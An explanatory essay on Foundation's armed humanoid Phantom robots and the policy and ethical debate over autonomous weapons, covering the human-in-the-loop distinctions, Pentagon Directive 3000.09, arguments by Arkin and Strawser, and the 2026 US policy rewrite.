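# Sankaet Pathak's armed humanoid robots and the debate over machines that decide to kill

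## Foundation, its robots and the July 2026 remarks

Sankaet Pathak is the chief executive of Foundation, a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can use the same spaces and tools. His previous company, Synapse, ran software that connected financial apps to the banks that held their customers' money. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. The banks found that they held $60 million to $90 million less than Synapse's records showed, according to *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator. Pathak started Foundation in 2024 with two co-founders. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) names them as Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc.

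Foundation Future Industries makes the Phantom, a black, faceless robot. The latest version, launched in November 2026 for heavy industry and defence, is six feet tall. Pathak told the BBC, in a June 2026 report reprinted by the Sri Lankan site Hiru News, that he wants the Phantom to fetch supplies, scout, inspect hazards and eventually fight with weapons designed for human hands. Several other makers of legged robots have ruled out arming theirs.

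### The Washington Post article

On Monday 20 July 2026 The Washington Post published an article by Ian Duncan about the Silicon Valley founders and investors who favour autonomous weapons. Pathak is its opening example. Jewish World Review, an American web magazine, also published the full text on 21 August. In that reprint of *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), "this month" still means July and "last month" means June. The 20 July date comes from Egypt Independent's *Armed robots, new military technology backed by Washington* (2026), a summary published on 21 July that refers to the Post's "Monday report".

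Two passages in the article concern robots that decide for themselves, both in Duncan's words. After describing a video from May in which a Phantom gingerly loads a mortar, Duncan writes that Pathak can envision a future of autonomous weapons, "with robots making quick decisions on the battlefield". Later, Duncan writes that Pathak foresees giving the robots more and more autonomy, "tapering the level of human involvement in situations where speed is of the essence". The example is a robot that could save lives but has less than a minute to act.

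In the directly quoted remarks, by contrast, Pathak defends the decision to arm robots at all. He says refusing to weaponize them makes no sense because "no one else shares that", and he names China and Russia. He says his goal is to protect innocent people and make the world more peaceful, and "You don't get there by getting bogged down by arbitrary lines you draw." None of the quoted sentences mentions a minute, a human supervisor, or who approves a shot.

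There is no particular reason to think Duncan paraphrased Pathak inaccurately, but the paraphrase lacks an important detail. "Tapering" could mean that a person still watches the robot and can call it off, or that nobody can.

Earlier coverage clarifies this a little. In March, TIME profiled the company in Campbell's *March of the Machines* (2026), which The Independent (Uganda) republished with additions as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). Foundation insisted then that it intended the Phantom to engage targets only with human approval. In the BBC's June report, Pathak held that a person should approve any use of lethal force before the robot acts, except where firing autonomously might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe, or in other cases where he thought human authorisation less critical. This, too, is paraphrase except for the words "in the loop". The three reports suggest that human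 approval is the default and that the robot with under a minute to act illustrates an exception. Pathak has not said on the record how wide the exceptions would be.

Pathak's July remarks have already become less precise in retelling. In Egypt Independent's summary, he asserts that the mortar video itself foreshadows a future of autonomous weapons. In Duncan's account, the video shows a slow, careful robot doing a loader's job, and Pathak imagines quick decisions only as a later development.

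### Autonomous weapons and the three loops

From here on, an autonomous weapon means one that, "once activated, can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the policy in 2012 and revised it as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the wording.

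An autonomous weapon is one that chooses and attacks targets by itself, whether or not it can move about unaided. The Phantom is an autonomous robot because an operator can give it a goal, such as mapping the inside of a building, and leave its software to work out the steps. It would become an autonomous weapon only if it carried a gun and could choose whom to shoot.

The rest of this discussion uses one example, in which a robot with a rifle enters a building that enemy fighters may be using and finds a person in a back room holding an object. This is close to what Foundation has in mind. Pathak proposes using armed robots to search buildings, among other jobs, because, he argues, doorways and corridors are where soldiers die. The object could be a rifle, a phone or a pair of scissors. The TIME article raises the question of how a robot would interpret a child running towards it with open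 scissors, a sight that any adult would understand at once.

Who decides what happens next depends on where the human stands:

- With a human in the loop, the robot stops and sends its camera picture to an operator. It cannot fire until the operator approves.
- With a human on the loop, the robot fires by itself if its software classes the person as a target. A supervisor watches the feed and can stop it, provided the supervisor makes out the object faster than the robot pulls the trigger.
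- With a human out of the loop, the robot acts by itself and no person is in a position to stop that particular shot. The designers may have intended this, or the walls may simply have blocked the radio.

(Direct remote control of the robot by a person, called teleoperation, raises none of this, because the operator does the aiming and the firing.)

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis on a national-security law site, matches these to the term "human on the loop". It roughly matches "human in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

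The loop language comes from academic debate, and the Pentagon's policy does not use it. The TIME article makes a common mistake in reporting that Pentagon protocols let automated systems engage only with a human green light. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the Directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It did require senior officials to conduct a demanding review of any new autonomous weapon, unless the weapon was exempt. The current standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Just Security explains, this does not oblige an operator to be in constant control. The US government told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately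 left the phrase flexible because the right level changes with the circumstances.

The human's role in the robot's decision to attack need not be a fixed property of the machine. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril, which can find, track and attack a target without help. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. So the company chooses to run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. An armed Phantom could work the same way, and an army could then taper the human role, as Duncan puts it, by changing its orders or a software setting, with no visible change to the robot.

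It can be hard to establish which arrangement was in force, even afterwards. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

The other complication is the phrase "specific target groups". The Pentagon's examples are a particular tank formation, flight of aircraft or flotilla, so "any hostile soldier" is probably too broad a category, though the policy does not define how narrow a group must be. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The problem is worse indoors. Suppose an operator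 approves an attack on four gunmen whom a drone saw enter a building, and 20 minutes later the robot finds one person in a back room. If the robot works out for itself that this is one of the four, it has done much of the selecting that was meant to be the operator's, even though a human was formally in the loop.

### Three rules of the law of war

The loops describe who makes the decision, and the law of war sets rules that the decision must follow. Those rules bind the people who plan and order an attack, whatever weapon they use. Three of them, written down in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, come up repeatedly in arguments about autonomous weapons.

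The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or people who have surrendered. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful and to keep civilian harm down. They must also call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

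In the back room, distinction involves telling whether the object is a rifle or a phone, and whether a person with a rifle is putting it down. If a family is sheltering behind a thin partition, proportionality also applies, which requires judging how much this one fighter matters. Precautions such as a second look from another angle, a shouted warning or a few seconds' wait should come before any shot, but there is little time for them in the cases Pathak has in mind.

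### What is in service

Some weapons already choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A radar transmitter is much easier to recognise than a gunman. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without any link to an operator.

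As of early December 2026, no army has announced a fully autonomous armed humanoid in service, and no news report describes one. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reported the latest candidate on 3 December, a military humanoid unveiled by China, but its stated jobs are reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work. The US Army is still running a competition to find out what humanoids might be good for, and *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) put mass-produced Terminators "a long way off". *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) found in October that wheeled robots keep the advantage in cost, endurance and survivability in Ukraine, where armies make serious use of ground robots. Pathak told the BBC that Foundation's pilot with the US military covers handling weapons but not firing them.

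Public reports are incomplete, since armies don't disclose everything they field. As of July, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed any offensive fully autonomous weapon, humanoid or otherwise, but it noted that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

### Who holds which position

The people and institutions in this dispute fall into four camps, with a good deal of variety inside each.

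- Pathak wants armed robots that can act without prior human approval in at least some urgent cases, because he believes they would save lives and that rivals will build them anyway. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, also backs weapons that work with no human intervention.
- The Trump administration wants the military to adopt AI faster and opposes international standards that might slow it down. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, and in December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the next step, a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed. Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, is no spokesman for this administration but defends the existing policy: in his account, human responsibility moves to an earlier point and never disappears.
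- UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants international law to ban autonomous weapons, and Pope Leo XIV has spoken out against their development. The International Committee of the Red Cross has joined Guterres in calling for a treaty against systems that work without "meaningful human control", meaning enough human understanding and influence over each use of force. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants binding rules.
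- Some of the companies that make the technology refuse to supply it for such weapons, or will do so only on conditions. Ryan Gariepy led the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics into the campaign against autonomous weapons about five years after founding it in 2009. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon this spring for guarantees that its model would not power fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI kept working with the military and says that it secured protections of its own.

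## Pathak's case for robots that decide when seconds count

Most of Pathak's public argument is about why armies should arm humanoids at all. His case for letting them fire without asking is much shorter and rests on the danger of waiting for an answer. He put it most clearly in April 2026, in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*. He said that ordinarily you probably want "a human in the loop before any kind of kill action", but he made exceptions for anti-drone guns and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets. He argued that those cannot wait for human reaction times because "the alternative is 100% certainty of fatality".

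Applied to a robot with a rifle, the argument is that people will sometimes die unless somebody, or something, shoots within seconds. An operator who has to study a camera picture and press a button may take longer. If the robot's software picks the right target often enough, a rule that makes it wait will lead to more innocent deaths than it prevents. All three claims are empirical, but the argument also depends on the moral premise that deaths from waiting matter as much as deaths from shooting too soon.

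Pathak borrows his moral premise from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first rule for robots forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. According to Duncan, Pathak concentrates on the second half of the rule and argues that armed robots will eventually be able to protect people. This misreads Asimov, because the rule has no exception for attackers, and a robot that shoots a gunman to save a hostage breaks the first half. But the premise is plausible without Asimov, since people don't expect a police officer to radio for permission while a gunman is killing hostages.

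Going from Iron Dome to an armed Phantom is a large step, however, because Iron Dome fires at rockets with nobody inside them, while the robot in the back room fires at a person who may be holding a phone. If the robot has gone in alone and the person does have a rifle, the army may lose a robot by waiting, but nobody dies from the delay. The argument therefore works only if somebody else is in danger, such as a hostage or a soldier following the robot through the door. Duncan's example does specify that the robot could save lives. The argument also depends on how often such cases come up with no operator able to answer in time, which is an empirical question.

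### Why arm a humanoid at all

Pathak's other arguments would apply even to a robot that asked permission for every shot.

He often cites rivalry with other countries. He told the Post that China and Russia don't share the refusal to arm robots, a theme he had also raised in his spring interviews. In March he told TIME, in the article that The Independent (Uganda) republished, that an arms race in humanoid soldiers was "already happening". In April, in Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, he said, "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it." This argument assumes that rivals will arm their robots whatever the United States does. If they do, American restraint protects nobody and leaves American soldiers facing armed robots.

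Rivalry with China is a serious reason to arm robots, but it doesn't settle who approves the shots. An army could have as many robots as China and still have an operator approve every attack. To justify autonomy, Pathak must also claim that robots that wait for approval would lose to robots that don't, which returns him to the argument about seconds. His view of the race is also stranger than his remarks to the Post suggest. He told TIME that he wants China, America and everybody else to have humanoid robots, because a cold war "forces everybody to innovate at a very fast pace".

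The building search is his most concrete example. He described it in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, a podcast interview recorded around Thanksgiving 2025. The published transcript is machine-generated and may contain small errors. Pathak said soldiers get hurt because they are the first body into a situation they don't yet understand, and a robot could go in first instead. Koetsier said the jobs Pathak had described so far were mostly moving, checking and building things. Pathak answered that at some point the robot would probably pull the trigger too. He said "you have to be first body in and deadly", because enemies won't expose themselves to a docile robot.

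A roboticist who knows the company, and who spoke to WIRED anonymously, agreed that the doorway is "where soldiers still die". The roboticist's example was Fallujah, where American troops went door to door looking for several thousand insurgents hidden among 10,000 buildings. (The roboticist placed this in the first Gulf War, but the battles for the city took place in 2004.)

Sending a robot first would plausibly spare soldiers, but Pathak's reason for making it deadly is weaker. An enemy who shoots at an unarmed robot still exposes himself, and one who knows the robot is armed has more reason to stay hidden. A better reason to arm the robot is that once it has found a gunman, a soldier must deal with him if the robot can't.

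Pathak's humanitarian argument uses the same example of a building. He told Business Insider that armies now rely on "brute force", either risking their soldiers or destroying a whole building to kill one person. A humanoid could walk in and "go directly to the target", he told The Wall Street Journal, in a remark quoted in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026). He was talking about a time when robots can reason and adapt their behaviour.

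Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* summarises a Euronews interview in which Pathak also argued that humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision, because anyone who wanted mass destruction would use a bomb, which is cheaper. He dismisses comparisons with killer-robot films on similar grounds, and sees no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones and other precision weapons already in use.

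The strength of this argument depends on what the army would otherwise have done. Even a fairly clumsy robot with a rifle would probably kill fewer bystanders than a bomb that flattens an apartment block, but it might well kill more than a trained squad or waiting outside until the target leaves. Cheap robots could also tempt commanders to raid buildings that they would otherwise have left alone.

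"Precision" is ambiguous here as well, since it can mean damaging a smaller area or choosing the right target. A bullet damages a smaller area than a bomb, whoever fires it, but that is no evidence that the robot can pick the right person to shoot. In April, Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reported that Foundation planned front-line deployments "where civilians are out of reach". That would be a prudent place to start, but precision would save the fewest civilians there.

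Pathak also argues that robots should be shaped like humans. He told Asplund, in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, that "the world's made for humans". He reached that view by touring factories, where carrying a car bumper takes two hands and a wheeled robot loses time turning in a tight space. His co-founder Mike LeBlanc extended the argument to weapons. He pointed out to TIME that the United States already owns large stocks of heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees, and said that a robot able to use them all "really unlocks the entire U.S. military". This argument supports giving robots hands and legs, but it would apply equally to a robot under complete remote control.

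Pathak's largest claim is that armed robots would deter war. If the US military had 100,000 robots and could show that they worked, he told Koetsier, "it would by and large end a lot of wars before they start". He compared this to nuclear weapons, which in his view have kept the United States and Russia from fighting each other directly. He said he wished that humans were not built to respond to strength, but that they are. LeBlanc makes a related prediction, that giant robot armies will cancel each other out and that fighting between them will become "an economic conflict". Both men are forecasting how governments would behave, and their only real precedent is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear war would kill the people who started it, and it is far from obvious that the prospect of losing robots would frighten a government as much.

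A force of that size would also be hard to staff, which is another argument for autonomy, though Pathak has made it about factories. He told Asplund that a company relying only on teleoperation needs one operator per robot per shift, so 10,000 robots working three shifts would need 30,000 operators. At that ratio, 100,000 robots would need 300,000. He prefers robots that work by themselves, with a person stepping in when the software makes a mistake. For an army, this is a good reason to let robots walk, climb and search unaided, but a much weaker reason to let them fire unaided. Robots fire far less often than they move, so one operator could approve shots for many robots, provided that they don't all find somebody at once.

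### How the line on human approval has moved

Foundation's founders have been talking about armed robots for only about a year and a half, and in that time they have changed how they describe the human's role.

- **Early 2025.** Firing hardly came up. Pathak told Asplund that the first jobs the Defense Department wanted done were in maintenance and logistics.
- **Later in 2025.** In NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*, Pathak said that AI would help to flag targets, chart paths and calculate trajectories, while people made the final decision to use a weapon. In the same report he predicted that warfare by air, land and sea would all be autonomous.
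- **November 2025.** The company explained that humans would operate the robots and decide whether to fire, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). Pathak told Koetsier that the robots would be like today's drones, "autonomous on how, but not on what". The software would handle movement, but not where to go or where to shoot.
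- **April 2026.** He told Business Insider that a human needs to sign off before a gun fires, except with weapons like anti-drone guns and Iron Dome.
- **June and July 2026.** His exceptions grew broader, first in the BBC report on Hiru News and then in Duncan's article.
- **November 2026.** Foundation supports defence uses on condition that a person keeps the final decision on the use of force, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. On the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026), in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов*, gives the same position. Both add that the company doesn't rule out arming the robots if the US military asks.

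Pathak's statements are not all consistent. Since the company began discussing weapons, the default has been that a person approves the shot, but the exceptions have changed. In November 2025 Pathak described where to shoot as simply "not autonomous". By April he allowed exceptions, but his examples were weapons that fire at drones and rockets. The June and July versions cover catastrophes, less critical cases and a robot with under a minute to save lives, and they don't limit the robot to shooting at objects. The July remarks were not a slip or a reporter's invention, since Pathak had defended a narrower exception in his own words three months before.

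The November 2026 statement has no exceptions. Taken literally, it rules out the robot in Duncan's example, because no person makes the final decision if the robot fires before anyone can answer. There are a few ways to reconcile the two. The company may have been describing the Phantom as it is now, when its defence work is mostly logistics, while Pathak was describing a later machine. Both accounts are second-hand, so the company or the reporters may have left the exceptions out. Or "final decision" may mean a commander's decision to send the robot in, which is close to how Horowitz, the former defence official, describes human responsibility under Pentagon policy. That last reading would make the promise nearly worthless, because a person also makes the final decision to lay a landmine.

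Even the 2025 formula was less clear-cut than it sounded, because software that flags the targets has already determined part of the "what", and the operator may have only seconds to disagree.

### The duty to spare soldiers

LeBlanc, who spent 14 years in the Marines and went on more than 300 combat missions, told TIME that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". Business Insider later attributed the phrase "moral imperative" to Pathak, who was contrasting front lines with kitchens. Pathak made a milder version of the claim to CNBC, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*. He said that replacing people in dangerous jobs is "the highest net good" robotics can achieve.

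The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave this idea its best-known scholarly form in *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely piloted drones. Under what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, a commander who orders someone to pursue a good end must not expose that person to lethal danger if a safer method would achieve the end as well. Armies already accept that it is wrong to send a technician to defuse a bomb by hand if a robot can do it. Strawser concluded that using drones is obligatory, other things being equal.

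The principle is a moral premise that few people would dispute. A second premise, partly moral and partly factual, is that the soldiers must be fighting for a justified cause, since Strawser saw no duty to make an unjust attack safer for the attackers. The remaining premises, which are empirical, are that the machine must do the job about as well as the person it replaces and that using it must not make things worse for others, including civilians. Strawser set aside doubts about whether the technology worked because he wanted to answer objections of principle. LeBlanc can't ignore those doubts, because if a Phantom is much worse than a marine at telling a gunman from a teenager, Strawser's duty to send the Phantom doesn't arise.

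Strawser's argument for keeping soldiers out of danger also leaves the decision to fire with a human. The drones he defended had pilots who chose when to fire. A Phantom that sends its camera picture to an operator two streets away protects the marine as well as one that shoots on its own, except where the delay would get another soldier killed. Strawser treated weapons that decide for themselves as a separate problem, and he later opposed them. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), he, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, and that even a machine that reached the right answers could not act for the right reasons. Strawser's work therefore supports LeBlanc's "moral imperative" as a case for using robots, but not for letting them decide when to fire.

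### Robots without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defended machines that decide to kill in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that they might eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers do. He didn't expect them to be perfect and thought doing better than humans would be enough. In TIME's summary, the case for humanoid soldiers rests on the same points: no fatigue, no fear and fewer stress-induced war crimes.

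Arkin's argument has five main premises.

1. Soldiers break the rules fairly often, and fear, anger and the urge to protect themselves are important causes. This is empirical. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq from 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect.
2. A robot need not fire in self-defence, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. This is partly a design choice and partly empirical, because it also depends on whether commanders will accept losing the robot. Phantoms currently cost around $100,000 each, according to Politis, which is expensive for something meant to be expendable.
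3. Its sensors and software can learn to identify lawful targets at least as well as a soldier can. This is empirical, and it is the premise that most needs evidence.
4. Engineers can turn the law of war into constraints that the software will reliably follow. This is also empirical. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed attack against such constraints and blocks the ones that fail.
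5. If robots would commit fewer violations than soldiers, that is a good enough reason to use them. This is a moral premise, and people who object to any machine deciding to kill, however accurately, reject it.

The first two premises are the most persuasive. In the back room, a frightened nineteen-year-old may shoot someone who is holding a phone, because mistaking a rifle for a phone could be fatal. A robot can step closer, shout a warning and look again. If the object turns out to be a rifle, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier. Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid a mistake people often make under stress, which is to interpret new information to fit what they already expect. His example was the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter.

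But Arkin's argument is hard to reconcile with Pathak's. For Arkin, the robot's main moral advantage is that it can take its time. Pathak wants it to be "first body in and deadly", and he would loosen human control when there is no time to check again. The two agree only about the case where somebody else will die in the next few seconds. The robot can't take its time then, so the case for letting it decide depends entirely on the third premise, that it can recognise the right target at a glance.

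Arkin was also more cautious than the companies that now make similar claims. He listed room clearing, which is very close to Pathak's example, among the jobs such robots might do. But he wanted them to work alongside human soldiers, on narrow missions where they were unlikely to meet civilians. He later supported a moratorium on deploying them until they could meet the standard he had set.

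## The US government's case for speed and flexible rules

The Pentagon may build and use weapons that choose their own targets if engineers test them and, for most new types, senior officials approve them. American policy has never included the kind of moratorium that Arkin came to support, and the Trump administration has ordered a rewrite of the existing rules as part of a push to adopt AI faster. At the United Nations, American officials have argued against a stricter international standard.

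### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued the latest public text of Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The directive covers weapons from design to battlefield use but excludes cyber tools, mines and anything unarmed, so it does not apply to a Phantom that only carries supplies. It would apply if the robot had a gun and its software helped find, track or attack targets.

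The central rule requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate". Some of the other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Whoever orders or operates the weapon must follow the law of war.

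None of this requires a person to approve each target. A commander could send a robot into one building for 20 minutes with instructions to shoot anyone carrying a rifle, and the Pentagon's reviewers might well decide that this involved enough human judgment.

The testing rules apply to all these weapons, including the ones that don't need senior approval. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Later software changes need further testing. But the directive sets no acceptable error rate. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is sensible, since no army requires its riflemen to make no mistakes, but it leaves officials to decide how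 many mistaken shootings are acceptable for each weapon.

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to pick targets themselves
- weapons that fire at objects, under an operator's supervision, to protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks
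- weapons that fire at objects, also under supervision, to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

Pathak's examples from April, anti-drone guns and Iron Dome, fit the second exemption. A Phantom that shot down drones attacking an uncrewed supply truck while a person supervised would probably qualify under the third. No exemption covers a weapon that decides for itself to shoot a person. The Pentagon therefore separates easy cases from hard ones roughly as Pathak did in April, and the robot with under a minute to save lives is a hard case.

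Even a hard case can still be approved under the Pentagon's rules. When the Pentagon released the 2023 revision, Horowitz, who led the office responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, reported this remark and his description of the revision as "not a major policy change". The new version was 24 pages long, up from 15, and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review. In a follow-up, Breaking Defense concluded that these additions turned a vague review into a procedure officials could carry out, without imposing major new limits.

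Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks and criticized, among other things, the secrecy around it. A 2019 report by Congress's research service had found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review since 2012. When Human Rights Watch and other groups attended a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore have no record from which to judge how strict the reviewers are. Their strictness matters more than almost anything in the directive's text, because the policy bans nothing and depends on the word "appropriate".

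### What an armed Phantom would have to pass

Suppose the US Army wanted a Phantom with a rifle for searching buildings. If the robot could shoot only at people an operator had chosen, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. It would still need testing and a legal review.

The robot would count as autonomous if its software included a mode for picking targets, even if operators normally left that mode off. An order to shoot any hostile soldier wouldn't make it semi-autonomous, because the glossary excludes "a general class of targets" from the specific groups an operator may select.

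These rules partly address the worry that an army could gradually reduce the human role by changing a setting. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. An enemy or a journalist might not be able to see the change, but making it without approval would break Pentagon policy.

An autonomous Phantom would have to go through these steps:

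1. **Approval before formal development.** The Pentagon's heads of policy and of research must both agree, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the way it selects targets takes account of risks to everyone else, and that testing plans and a preliminary legal review exist.
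2. **Testing.** For a building search, realistic conditions ought to include dark rooms, families, fighters trying to surrender, and enemies who have worked out what the software looks for. The directive leaves the details to the testers.
3. **Approval before fielding.** The head of acquisition replaces the head of research, and the three officials now need demonstrated results where plans were enough before. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the robot quickly if it does something unintended. The full legal review must be complete.
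4. **New approval after large changes.** Both approvals start again if the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different. Foundation has talked of starting on front lines out of reach of civilians. Approval for an emptied trench line would not cover an apartment block.

The Pentagon can delay or avoid the reviews in two ways. First, formal development begins only after an early design stage, and "fielding" excludes tests and experiments, so engineers could build and try out a prototype before senior officials review it. Second, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". An army losing soldiers every day as they entered buildings would have a fairly good claim to urgent need, and Pathak expects armed humanoids to be most useful in that situation.

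The walls of the back room might also block the robot's radio. The directive lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, and designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. It does not require a robot that loses its link to hold fire. Reviewers could insist on that, or they could accept a robot that keeps operating within the area and time its commander set.

So current policy would allow the robot in Duncan's example if the tests convinced three senior officials. Something other than a lack of permission in principle keeps such a robot out of service.

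### The June 2026 memorandum and the rewrite

The push for speed was under way by January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Breaking Defense (2026), one of its projects will develop semi-autonomous software agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

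President Trump followed on 5 June with a directive to the national-security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a Biden-era memorandum. Trump writes that previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", while rivals kept deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

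Only one paragraph of the memorandum deals with Directive 3000.09. It gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and requires a review of the directive every year after that. The update must keep up with fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general aims. Trump does not instruct the Pentagon to loosen or tighten the review of new weapons.

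The memorandum's general aims require military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That definition fits a supervisor on the loop better than an operator who approves each shot. The passage on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders responsible for preventing them. The privacy group EPIC criticized the memorandum even on these subjects, saying in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Accountability for killing the wrong person doesn't come up. Under the memorandum, no company should be able to block or disable AI that the military depends on, a point of contention after the Pentagon's dispute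 with Anthropic.

By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public report of a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text it hasn't published. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the policy, and any account of the changes is a guess. The yearly review is new, because the first version stood for just over ten years. Just Security argued in July for updating the definitions without overhauling them.

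The only official description of the department's thinking comes from an unnamed Pentagon official quoted in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news site NOTUS. The official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". As quoted, the statement is wrong, because the directive contains no such requirement. Perhaps the official meant that a human always gives the order to use the weapon. If the department does plan to write "in the loop" into the new version, the rewrite would be stricter than the policy it replaces. That would be surprising, because the memorandum behind the rewrite is about removing obstacles.

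Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him. He feared that officials would move too fast to think through the consequences. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, worried more about rules that would be out of date within six months, and wanted the discussion to consider what adversaries were doing.

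Horowitz, who was given the job of updating the directive in 2022, was fairly relaxed about the rewrite. He said that his version was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that work, especially since a faulty robot could shoot them. That interest protects civilians less well, because a robot that always recognised American uniforms but sometimes mistook a civilian's phone for a rifle would still seem quite reliable to the squad using it.

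### The argument at the United Nations

The administration defended flexible rules most directly at this year's UN talks on autonomous weapons. Duncan quotes an American official, from archived video, as saying that "Human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed, even when legally compliant". The official argued that the group should therefore not develop a standard that stigmatises innovation and holds back technology. American officials also said at the talks that AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate".

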